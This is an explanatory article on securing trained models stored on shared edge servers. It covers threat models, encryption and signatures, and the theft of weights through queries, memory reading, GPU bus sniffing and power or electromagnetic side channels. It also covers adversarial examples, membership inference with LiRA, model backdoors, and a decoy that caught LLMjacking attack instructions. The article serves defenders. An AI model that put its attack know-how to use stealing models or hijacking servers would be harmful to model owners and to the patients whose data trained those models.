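# Storing trained models privately on edge servers: threats, encryption and access control

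## What a model vault is and what it must do

A model vault is a store on an edge server that holds trained machine-learning models and gives them only to authorised parties. An edge server is a computer near the people and sensors it serves, outside the central cloud data centres. Whoever trained a model deposits it in the vault, and other parties can then ask to obtain it, query it or learn from it. *Leveraging The Edge-to-Cloud Continuum for Scalable Machine Learning on Decentralized Data* (Abdelmoniem, 2023) proposed such vaults as one component of a system for exchanging models, but left open how to secure them. Anyone building one has to borrow from work on file encryption, protected processors and the theft of models from phones and cloud services.

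In a hypothetical example, clinic A has trained an image classifier that sorts medical scans by diagnosis, and it stores the 58 MB file on an edge server run by an outside company. In *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access*, Ali, Tiberti and colleagues (2026) tested their protocol for sharing models between edge machines on files of similar size, averaging 57.9 MB. Clinic B's own classifier misses one condition too often, so it asks for clinic A's. Clinic A is willing to share the model with clinic B, but not with the company that runs the server. It also owes its patients some assurance that nobody can find out from the model whose scans were used to train it.

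### A trained model as a file

A trained model has two parts. The architecture specifies which operations the computer carries out on an image, and in what order. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned.

Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation describes a model file that opens with eight bytes giving the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers by name, with its number type, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers themselves follow the header. At four bytes per weight, clinic A's 58 MB come to roughly 15 million weights.

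Nothing in such a file restricts its use. Anyone who can read the numbers and knows the architecture can run the model on any suitable computer. The names and dimensions in the header reveal much of the architecture. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner does not notice when someone makes one.

Opening a model file can also be dangerous, because pickle, an older Python format, can run arbitrary code when someone loads a file. Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace it. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains that loading a safetensors file cannot start a program on the reader's machine, since the file holds only numbers and their description. This protection matters to a company that accepts model files from strangers.

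### Why models sit on edge servers

"Edge" is a loose term. In *SoK*, a survey of security and safety in edge AI, Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) include everything from wearable gadgets to small data centres on factory sites, as long as the computing happens close to the source of the data. It helps to distinguish edge devices, such as phones, sensors, cameras and microcontrollers, from edge servers, which are more powerful machines that many devices or several organisations can share.

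The Linux Foundation's *Open Glossary of Edge Computing* (2020) places edge servers in offices and factories, at cell towers and in telephone exchanges, and at regional data centres somewhat further away. It gives typical delays of up to 30 milliseconds for the sites nearest the radio masts and 30 to 100 milliseconds for the regional ones. Many edge sites are unstaffed most of the time, with technicians visiting only for repairs, which makes them risky places to keep a valuable model. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that models on low-powered edge devices are easier to steal and tamper with than models behind the layered defences of a data centre. A server in a locked cabinet at a telephone exchange is better protected than those devices but less protected than a data centre.

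People accept this exposure for several reasons. The most familiar is shorter delay, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) estimates response times for one robot-control model running on one type of data-centre chip in different places. A response takes 27.8 milliseconds from an edge server over 5G and 273.4 from a slow cloud server over 4G, but only 23.4 from a fast cloud server over a wired connection. The chip accounts for about 3 milliseconds in each case, so nearly all of the difference comes from the network.

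*Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) reports that vehicles detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier with a detector in the cloud, at a median round trip of 22 milliseconds, than with one on board. This was because the cloud had faster hardware and ran a larger, more accurate model. The result counts against weak on-board computers more than against edge servers, which can have fast hardware of their own.

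Poor coverage strengthens the case for nearby servers, but only for those on the same site as the device. *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (2026) measured mobile connections from several places in Norway. At a site with patchy coverage, the slowest one per cent of round trips took around 660 milliseconds or more, whichever cloud region the data went to. Since the region made so little difference, the weak radio link was probably the main cause, and it would also delay traffic to a nearby server on the other side of that link.

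Storing a model at the edge can also save bandwidth. *APEX* (2026) describes a forecasting model for wireless networks whose 40 MB file can be sent once to a Wi-Fi access point, where it replaces the upload of about 130 MB of measurements a day. *APEX* tested the model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer far smaller than an edge server, but the saving comes from keeping the data local and does not depend on the machine's computing power.

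For the two clinics, the rules about patient data matter most. A scan may not be allowed to leave the building, while a one-second delay in diagnosis is usually acceptable. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital that ran language models on its own isolated network. The project still had to satisfy the board of directors, the data protection officer, the information security officer, the works council and the compliance department. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a system for breast-cancer team meetings that ran speech recognition and a language model on a single local machine, so that recordings and transcripts stayed inside the institution. The trial used no real patient data. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a local model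 keeps working when the connection fails.

In both hospital projects, the institution kept its models on hardware it controlled. A vault on someone else's server serves a different need, which is to let clinic B benefit from what clinic A learned without either clinic sending its scans anywhere.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Abdelmoniem wanted an alternative to federated learning, in which many devices train one common model in rounds and a central server combines their results. Slow or absent devices delay the rounds, and differences between devices can lower the common model's quality. In Abdelmoniem's design, the parties train separately, at their own pace, and trade finished models. The system matches them much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. *Towards a Decentralized Collaborative Framework for Scalable Edge AI* (Abdelmoniem, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) keeps this design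 and adds detail to some of its steps.

Clinic A trains a classifier on its own scans, alone or with partners, and asks the system to store it in a vault on an edge server. The service then finds out how good the model is by either running it on a public dataset or asking other parties to test it. Neither paper discusses the fact that both methods require someone to run the model before any requester has appeared, so clinic A is already trusting the service or the testers with at least the use of it.

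Clinic B now sends a request to a discovery service. The request can be as specific as the example in both papers, a classifier that must reach at least 90 per cent accuracy on one particular class. Abdelmoniem and colleagues envisage finding a match through a directory or distributed ledger that describes each model by its task, the dataset behind it and its measured performance, and that forwards requests towards the model's owner. This detail makes the directory useful, but it also lets anyone who can search it learn what clinic A has and roughly how A made it. Clinic B's request, in turn, reveals to the service where B's own classifier is weak.

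Transfer can happen in two ways. Clinic B can obtain a copy of A's model and use distillation, which means training its own model to reproduce the behaviour of A's. This puts a copy outside the vault for good. Or B can send its own model to an edge or cloud server that does the distillation, which suits parties with little computing power. The server then needs both models in usable form at once, so B's model is as exposed to the operator as A's.

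The two papers don't make clear who approves clinic B's requests. The 2024 design forwards requests to the owner, but both papers list finding a model without involving other learners as an advantage of the system. Clinic A may approve each request itself, or it may set a rule in advance that the vault applies.

Both papers cover protection only briefly. One of Abdelmoniem's aims for the design is to "securely store a representation of the models in vaults", and the later paper adds that vaults "ensure only authorized access to clients' models". Neither paper gives a threat model (a description of which attackers the vault must withstand and what they can do), an encryption scheme or a protocol for granting access, and both leave secure storage to future work. The papers' simulations tested the exchange of knowledge, finding that learners gained accuracy by distilling a shared model, but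 did not test the vault's storage.

Other projects use similar names for different things. Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) announced a hosted service in which Cohere, a language model developer, runs models on machines reserved for each customer. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, customers choose from Cohere's own models and a list of open ones, and the service chiefly protects the privacy of their prompts and responses. AI-VAULT, described in Huawei's *Overall Solution*, manages the keys that let edge devices decrypt protected model files. *Graph in the Vault*, by Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), presents GNNVault, which splits a graph neural network, a model for data about connections such as which products people buy together, so that a small private part runs in protected hardware. AI-VAULT and GNNVault could each supply part of a model vault, but neither stores models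 for other parties to request.

### Owner, operator and requester

The owner trains the model and deposits it, the operator runs the edge server, and the requester asks to use the model. Wingarz and colleagues similarly distinguish AI service providers, operators and users, and note that one party often has several roles at the edge. The vault is hard to build mainly because an outside company runs the server. If clinic A kept the server in its own basement, it would be both owner and operator, and much of the difficulty would disappear.

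Clinic A has reason to worry about that company because an operator may have administrator rights over the machine and can also open the case. *Graph in the Vault* assumes "honest-but-curious" attackers, who leave the system working as it should but look at everything they can. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes a worse adversary, who controls the device's ordinary software after the initial set-up and wants to steal the model. Encrypting the file defeats a curious operator who reads the disk, but a hostile one can still delete the file, replace it, restore an older version or turn clinic B away.

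Clinic A has different worries about clinic B, because B is supposed to have access to the model. B may pass the model on to others, sell it, or examine it for information about A's patients. B may also work with the operator and give it a key that A meant for B alone.

The requester also takes risks. The classifier may perform worse on B's scans than its directory entry suggests. It may also contain a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into the weights that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. A safe file format does not prevent this, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Ali and colleagues leave checking for malicious models before publication to future work, so their protocol lets B confirm who published a model but not whether it is harmless.

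The operator, the remaining party, has the same concerns as any company that stores other people's files. A file might compromise the server, and the other parties might blame the company for a leak it did not cause. An operator that cannot read the models has a good defense against such blame.

### Four cryptographic tools

Most designs for protecting stored models rest on the same few tools, and the protocol of Ali and colleagues uses all of them.

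Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble a file and to restore it, and is fast enough for large files. Ali and colleagues encrypt each model with a new random 256-bit key, and the stored file is useless without that key. Clinic A then has to get the key to clinic B without the operator seeing it.

Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. Clinic B publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only clinic B can decrypt it. Public-key methods are slow on large amounts of data, so clinic A encrypts the 58 MB with a symmetric key and uses B's public key only to encrypt that short key.

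A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always yields the same hash, and with a good function there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. If clinic B has the correct hash from a reliable source, it can detect even a change to a single weight.

With a digital signature, B no longer needs a reliable source for each file. Clinic A computes the signature from the hash and its private key, and anyone with A's public key can check that A signed exactly this file. B must still be sure that the public key belongs to A, because an operator who swaps the model can just as easily swap a key stored beside it.

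### What the vault must guarantee

A vault's requirements depend on who the parties are and whom they distrust. Wingarz and colleagues name the classical security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and treat privacy as a separate requirement. Oesch and colleagues give a longer list for edge AI that includes correct execution and recovery after a break-in. A vault that gives models to some people and not others also needs access rules.

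A vault must keep the model confidential at rest, in transit and in use. At rest, the file is on the operator's disk, and encryption protects it if the key is kept elsewhere. Encryption also protects the file in transit between clinic A, the server and clinic B. Protecting the model in use is harder, because an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights to compute with them. Oesch and colleagues warn that a network may be encrypted in storage and still expose its parameters while it runs. The weights are never readable on the server if it only passes an encrypted file to B, but they become readable when it evaluates the model, answers queries or distils the model, unless the hardware or a special method of computing prevents this.

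Integrity means that clinic B receives the model that clinic A deposited, complete and unaltered. A signature lets B check that A signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. However, an old version of the classifier still has a valid signature, so an operator could serve it after A has corrected a dangerous error. B therefore also needs a way to tell which version is current. Meeting one goal also does not guarantee the others. As Oesch and colleagues point out, an officially released model can still contain a backdoor, so neither secrecy nor a genuine signature makes it safe to use.

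Selective access means that clinic A can admit clinic B and refuse everyone else, and perhaps allow B to do some things with the model and not others. Ali and colleagues attach a policy to each model that says, for instance, whether a requester may only run it or may also train it further. But their requester receives the decrypted weights, and after that the policy holds only if the requester chooses to follow it. Revocation, the withdrawal of access granted earlier, has the same limit. A can cut B off later if B only sends queries to a model that stays on the server, but once B has a copy, A can only refuse it new versions.

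A vault must also deliver the model when an authorised party needs it, and the owner depends on the operator for this even if the model is encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service built so that its operators cannot read customers' data, but it still lists the infrastructure operator's ability to stop the environment among the remaining risks. Abdelmoniem's claim that the exchange has no single point of failure holds for the training, which needs no central server, but a model stored in only one vault is unavailable when that vault's server goes down. Measures that keep the model secret can also make it less available. If the server must fetch a key from a distant machine each time it starts the model, an outage stops the model from starting, even though working through outages was one of the reasons for putting it at the edge.

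The last requirement is to protect clinic A's patients from membership inference, an attack that uses a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models tend to respond a little differently to examples they have trained on. If clinic A trained only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's scan was in the training set discloses their diagnosis. Encryption does not protect against clinic B, which has the weights with A's permission. Keeping the weights in the vault and giving B only the model's answers makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Wingarz and colleagues note that it can succeed even when the attacker sees only the model's final label. Clinic A therefore has to limit what the model reveals about its patients before depositing it in the vault.

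## How models are stolen from edge servers and devices

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, by reading its weights from a machine that is running it, or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation. The attacker's access mostly determines which of these methods are possible, and Oesch and colleagues sort attackers on edge AI into four profiles by their access.

An attacker with query access can choose inputs and see the answers that the system gives to any user. Software control means running an application, a driver or the whole operating system on the machine. Device capture means holding the hardware, so that the attacker can read its storage, connect to its debugging ports and measure its power use and electromagnetic emissions. Laboratory access adds the equipment to strip a chip of its packaging and place probes on the circuits inside. In clinic A's case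 the profiles might look like this:

| Profile | Who it could be | What they could take |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Clinic B, or someone with B's password | A functional copy, which answers much as the original does |
| Software control | The operator, or an intruder with administrator rights | The exact weights, from an unencrypted file or from memory |
| Device capture | A burglar, or a visiting technician | The stored file, the architecture, perhaps some of the weights |
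| Laboratory access | A state, or a very well-funded competitor | Possibly the keys inside the chip, and with them the file |

The company that runs the server fits both of the middle rows. The profiles also aren't strictly ranked by capability. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and a thief who carries off a server does not automatically control a protected area inside its processor. Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to also state how many queries or measurements the attacker can make, how much time and equipment they have, and how many devices they have captured.

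### Open servers and hijacked use

Anyone on the internet can query a model server that its owner has left open. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen access keys or probing for configuration files.

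One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack. They told the model to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Symantec calls this LLMjacking. The attackers get free computing and stay anonymous, while the server's owner pays the bill. Likely targets include self-hosted model servers that are open by default and test systems set up in a hurry.

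The request count measures the interest that one decoy attracted, so it doesn't show how many real servers attackers have taken over. This attack also didn't involve stealing weights. A hijacked model stays on the owner's server, and the owner can end the abuse by closing the port. But an outsider who can send unlimited scans to clinic A's classifier can also start copying it.

### Copying a model through its answers

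Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its answers. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a training problem. The attacker sends inputs x₁ to x_N to the original model f, keeps the answers, and trains a substitute f′ to minimize the sum of ℓ(f′(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)), where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. N cannot exceed the query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can afford or can send without being stopped. The attacker can learn more from answers that include a confidence score for each diagnosis than from labels alone.

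This is the same procedure as distillation, but without the owner's consent. It normally produces a functional copy with different weights. Some published attacks do recover exact weights from the model's answers alone, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple networks. These attacks do not work on the larger image networks that the paper studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

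In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ML-Doctor, a set of published extraction tools. ML-Doctor could not load any of the eight suitable models they had found in real Android apps, so they repeated the original researchers' experiment and got an accuracy of 92 to 94 per cent. This high figure therefore applies only to laboratory datasets.

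ML-Doctor also assumes an attacker who knows the training data and has more of the same kind. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) found that access to similar data matters more to the success of an extraction than how cleverly the attacker chooses queries. Attackers often lack such data, which makes many published results look more threatening than they are. Clinic B is an exception because it has an archive of real scans of the same type and permission to send them.

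Nayan and colleagues doubt that extraction is practical on small devices, because even an efficient attack might need 10,000 queries and the extra power consumption would be noticeable. Nobody would notice the extra consumption on a server with mains power. The server's logs would record the queries, but a clinic that sends scans every working day could spread 10,000 queries over a year without looking unusual.

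### Unencrypted files

Copying an unencrypted file is far simpler than any of this for an attacker who can read the disk, and evidence from phones suggests that many developers leave their model files unencrypted. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. They tested for encryption by measuring how random each file looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random, unlike ordinary weights. In 602 of the apps, or 41 per cent, the models had no encryption, so anyone who downloaded the app could extract them from the package.

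Nayan and colleagues later ran the same tool on about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which only about 3,000 were distinct, because many apps contain the same ones. The tool could read 48.81 per cent of all the models and 33.83 per cent of the distinct ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 41 per cent, because Sun and colleagues counted apps rather than models. Within the newer collection, the readable share rose over the four years.

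The most recent count, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers models that Apple builds into its own operating systems. It found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files, about a third, collected mostly from the system images that Apple distributes publicly. The test checked whether a sample of each weight file made sense as ordinary numbers. Of the 281 separate weight files that passed, 43 did so only on samples in which every value was the same, so a stricter test leaves 238. The collection also includes copies of the same model from several platforms. Because the count covers only one company's system files, it can't be compared with the surveys of apps.

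Encryption helps little if the key is stored next to the file. Nayan and colleagues mention earlier work that found decryption keys inside the app packages. The same mistake on an edge server would let the operator, who can read the whole disk, decrypt clinic A's model.

These surveys describe the habits of app developers more than the risk to any particular server. A phone app can put copies of its model on millions of strangers' phones, whereas an edge server holds a single copy behind a login. However, the server's operator, much like a phone's owner, has physical access to the machine and as much time as they need to extract the model.

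### Stolen credentials and insiders

Someone with a valid password can copy a model file without knowing anything about machine learning. Oesch and colleagues describe how hackers in 2021 got into 150,000 customer cameras made by Verkada, whose security cameras analyse video on the device. The hackers also obtained addresses, audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials. Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data or put proper controls on its network. The hackers were not after models, but an intruder with the same kind of access to clinic A's server could have copied the classifier in seconds.

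Two early leaks of language models came from people who had legitimate access and did not need to attack a server. In March 2023 someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan, shortly after its developer, Meta, began giving the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks resemble the case in which clinic A gives clinic B a copy and somebody at B passes it on. Known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens, because copying a file leaves the original in place and companies have little reason to announce a loss.

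*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, gives the broadest list of such routes. It describes 38 ways of attacking the weights of advanced models and sorts them into nine groups. Only one group is specific to AI. The others are common security threats, including unauthorised code, stolen credentials, weaknesses in access control, tampering by suppliers, physical break-ins, and the bribery or extortion of staff.

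RAND also defines five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand. Level one should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend, level two a capable, opportunistic professional hacker, and level three criminal syndicates and insiders. The two highest levels cover state operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion at level five. RAND wrote these levels for developers of the most powerful models, and an attacker is very unlikely to spend $1 billion to steal a classifier for medical scans. But insiders are a threat from level three, and a model stored on another company's server is exposed to them from the first day because the operator's staff already have access to the machine.

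### Reading weights from memory

Encrypting a model file on disk protects it only until the model runs. The decrypted weights are then in memory, where an attacker who controls the device's software can look for them. Sun and colleagues found them with a tool that watches an app as it loads its model. They recovered models that developers had encrypted several times over, and reported success with 66 per cent of protected apps. That percentage must refer to the apps they ran, because the 18 distinct models they recovered appear in only 347 apps, which is 43 per cent of the apps they counted as having protected models.

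Nayan and colleagues used the same tool but could not extract a complete model. They tried ten, picked at random from the 27 distinct encrypted models in their collection that were in one of the two file formats the tool handles. Some apps resisted the monitoring software. Others would not start the model without a phone number from a particular country or an account with a local bank. The tool also could not reliably identify where in memory a model began and ended.

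DeMistify, a newer tool, did much better. It made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73 per cent) usable outside their intended purpose, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026). The tool identifies the code an app needs to run its model, then runs that code with scripts, bypassing licence checks. The attacker can then use the model for free, but does not necessarily get its weights in a form that could be moved to another machine.

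Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, conclude that stealing models from phones remains "far from trivial", because developers use their own encryption methods and unusual software. These difficulties give clinic A little protection, because the obstacles that stopped Nayan and colleagues were specific to phone apps written by strangers. The operator of an edge server starts the model itself, knows which software runs it and doesn't need a bank account to start it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a model that Google installs on Android phones, explains that someone with privileged access can fairly easily intercept a model as it loads, because most software for running models is open source. None of these studies tested this on an edge server, but the step they found hardest was getting the app to run its model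 under observation, and the operator of an edge server runs the model every day.

Many edge servers, unlike most phones, have a separate graphics processor (GPU) that receives the model's weights over a connection called PCIe, where they can be stolen. Nayan and colleagues describe the Hermes attack, which recorded unencrypted traffic on this connection and reconstructed the model with its original architecture and weights. The attacker needs a recording device on the connection, and its buffer size limits how much it can capture. A vault that protects the main memory but sends unencrypted weights to the GPU would still be vulnerable to this attack.

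An attacker with software control but no administrator rights learns less. If the operator rents space on the server to several customers, one of them can observe how the others' programs use the shared hardware. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an attack on edge devices that inferred a model's architecture and the size of its input images from the timing of a shared cache (a small, fast memory). The attack did not obtain the weights, but the information it gathered made a later extraction through queries up to 5.8 times more effective. Another attack used timing records from a mobile GPU to identify architectures with 97.2 per cent accuracy, even after the names of the operations were disguised.

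The usual defense against theft from memory is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware designed to keep the operating system and the operator from reading its contents. If a vault uses a TEE, the attacker may have to measure the chip from outside instead.

### Power and electromagnetic signals

A chip uses slightly more power and gives off a slightly different electromagnetic signal when more of its bits change. Because the bits depend on the model's weights, measurements of the power or the signal contain information about the weights. Attacks that use such by-products of computation are called side-channel attacks. Researchers first developed them in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards.

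A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. If the attacker knows the inputs and the sum so far, each possible value of the next weight gives a different prediction of how many bits will change. The attacker records the signal over many runs with different inputs (each recording is called a trace) and looks for the value whose predictions best match the traces. The attacker then repeats the procedure for the following weight.

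In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights this way from two small Nvidia computers used in robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Their attacker has to open the device, place a probe near the chip, already know the model's architecture, and own an identical device for practice. Collecting the traces took ten days on the older Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. Recovering each weight then took five to six minutes of computing.

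Recovering the 15 million weights in clinic A's classifier at six minutes each would take about 170 years. A thousand machines dividing the work might finish in two months, so the *BarraCUDA* paper considers models of moderate size to be within reach of a well-resourced attacker. These estimates assume the method works as well on the last layer of the network as on the first.

Qaiss and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, have since shown that side-channel attacks probably don't scale to whole networks. They note that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layers. They tried to recover whole trained networks in a simulation that gave the attacker noise-free measurements, called traces. Under these ideal conditions, finding the exact weights of even a simple network can take more than 150,000 traces, compared with fewer than ten for the key of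 the standard cipher AES.

Rounding can make a model's weights harder to recover from a device's signals. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running sum is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. Two different weights can then produce the same signal, and no number of measurements at that point can tell them apart. A classifier also discards information as it works toward an answer, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next and give the attacker less to compare. Attacks designed for ciphers transfer badly to classifiers because ciphers mix their data thoroughly.

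An approximate copy of a model is often enough for a thief. Qaiss and colleagues found that a copy with about the same accuracy takes far fewer traces than an exact one, but that the number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. An eight-layer network took 5,000 noise-free traces and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier that they count as 21 layers, 200,000 were not enough. Even a little noise could increase the number of traces needed a hundredfold, and at a realistic noise level the first layer alone needed more than ten million.

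*Guess My Weight* (2026) reports reliable recovery with far fewer traces, only a few hundred. But it targeted a single weight, and the attacker had first built a profile of how the signal depends on the weight's value. Deeper layers would still be difficult to recover, because errors in the weights already recovered distort every later prediction.

The architecture is much easier to get than the weights. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano and easily told them apart by their electromagnetic signals. *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel* uses the same board's power consumption and reports success rates of up to 96.7 per cent in what it calls a closed world and 87.5 per cent in an open one. This would be a small loss for clinic A, because many image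 classifiers use a published architecture and the value lies in the weights.

These experiments all used hardware much smaller than a typical edge server. A larger GPU performs more calculations at once, and *BarraCUDA* identifies this parallelism as a main source of noise. But a server's operator can take measurements undisturbed for months, and *Kraken* (2026) investigates electromagnetic attacks on neural networks both close to the chip and from further away. For now, an operator who can read the memory has no reason to use side channels, which become useful only when a vault blocks the easier routes.

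An attacker who exposes the chip in a laboratory would probably go for the keys inside it, since one key decrypts the whole model file and the alternative is to extract millions of weights. Oesch and colleagues warn that no defence on their list should count as resistant to such an attacker unless its physical protection has been separately justified. On an edge server, justifying that protection mostly means knowing who can take the machine away and for how long.

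### Using a stolen copy against the others

When someone steals the classifier, Clinic A loses its investment. The weights may also help the thief find out whose scans the clinic used for training, and they make it easier to fool every other copy of the model.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the answer and adjust them all in the most harmful direction, whereas one who can only query the model must use trial and error or test alterations on a substitute. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an experiment on 244 models from real apps, which the developers had converted into a form that gives answers but does not support this calculation. The tool REOM converted 92.6 per cent of them back into a form that supports it.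 Attacks using the recovered models then succeeded 89.03 per cent of the time, compared with 10.23 per cent for ordinary attacks without access to the model's internals.

The attacker can test the altered scan privately on the stolen copy until it works before using it. If ten hospitals received the same classifier from the vault, the scan will fool it in all ten. Oesch and colleagues add that adversarial examples often work on other models trained for the same task, so a hospital with a somewhat different version is also at risk. Giving every site its own variant of the model might limit the damage, but they consider it an open question by how much.

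Identical copies of models are common. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 model files from Apple's iPad software with their iPhone counterparts, and all 22 matched exactly. The 18 models that Sun and colleagues took from memory were used in 347 apps.

The attacker still has to get the altered input to the model. Huang and colleagues consider this the main obstacle on phones, where the user normally decides what the camera captures. In a hospital, the attacker would have to be someone who can change a scan between the scanner and the classifier, or a patient or doctor who deliberately submits an altered image, perhaps for an insurance claim.

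Research on defences has paid little attention to adversarial examples. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for models running on phones and other edge devices. They selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, and their stated total of 71 apparently includes ten earlier surveys. Model theft is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers cover adversarial examples, but none of the defences is aimed at them.

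This imbalance is partly due to how the reviewers searched: they used terms such as "on-device inference" and "TinyML" and left out work on servers. They found only two papers on physical attacks, although Nayan and colleagues had already listed 14 attacks that use memory traffic, timing, power or similar signals. The search would also have missed general methods for making image classifiers more robust, unless the methods had been tested on a small device. The review is better evidence that designers of protected edge systems work on keeping the weights secret. Such a system could protect clinic A's file perfectly and still leave the classifier open to a doctored scan from someone who had copied the model by querying it and collecting its answers.

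## What released weights reveal about the training data

Once clinic B has decrypted clinic A's classifier, encryption no longer protects A's patients. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the model's errors on those patients' scans, and this leaves traces even though the file doesn't list the patients. B, or anyone B gives the file to, can look for these traces.

The best-studied attack is membership inference, which tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set. Other attacks try to recover facts about the whole training set, or the records themselves.

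### Counting confident identifications

The simplest membership inference attack uses the loss, the number that training minimizes. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. Because training lowers the loss on the training scans, the attacker guesses that any scan with a loss below some threshold was in the training set.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested a loss-based attack on a classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs. On an equal mix of members (images from the training set) and non-members, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time. But on the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its success came from correctly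 identifying images with high losses as non-members.

Average accuracy can overstate the danger of a useless attack or understate the danger of a harmful one. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone, because it is certain about a few people.

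They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the loss attack on their photographs had a true-positive rate of zero. Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Because the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, a high value doesn't prove that the attacker can identify any member with confidence.

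### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss attack fails because some images are easier than others. A model may have a low loss on a textbook example of a fracture whether or not it trained on that example. Carlini and colleagues correct for this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many "shadow models" of the same kind on similar data, half of them with the scan in question and half without it.

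For each shadow model, the attacker computes log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. These values roughly follow one bell curve for models that trained on the scan and another for models that did not. The attacker computes the same value for clinic A's model and divides its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests that A trained on the scan. The attacker can reduce the computation by training only models without the scan, before knowing whom to look for, and the attack performs only slightly worse.

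With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of the training examples for a classifier with ten classes and 27.6 per cent for one with a hundred. For a small language model, it identified 1.4 per cent.

How much B learns also depends on how many of the people it tests were in A's training set. Suppose B tests 10,000 of its own patients, 100 of whom were in the training set because they also went to clinic A. At the rates for the ten-class model, B would correctly identify about 8 people as being in the training set and wrongly identify about 10, so more than half of its positive results would be false.

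*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) raises this objection and concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's effectiveness. LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers took standard precautions against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) or started from a model trained on other data. Neither precaution made the models less accurate. The few people the attack flagged most confidently also changed from run to run, although the overall ranking of records by risk was more stable.

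Clinic A should take these precautions, but they may not be enough. Carlini and colleagues also trained their models with standard measures against overfitting, and still identified some members of the training set. Before depositing its classifier, the clinic could run LiRA on it and use the ranking to see which patients' scans are easiest to identify as training data.

### Whether the attacker needs the weights

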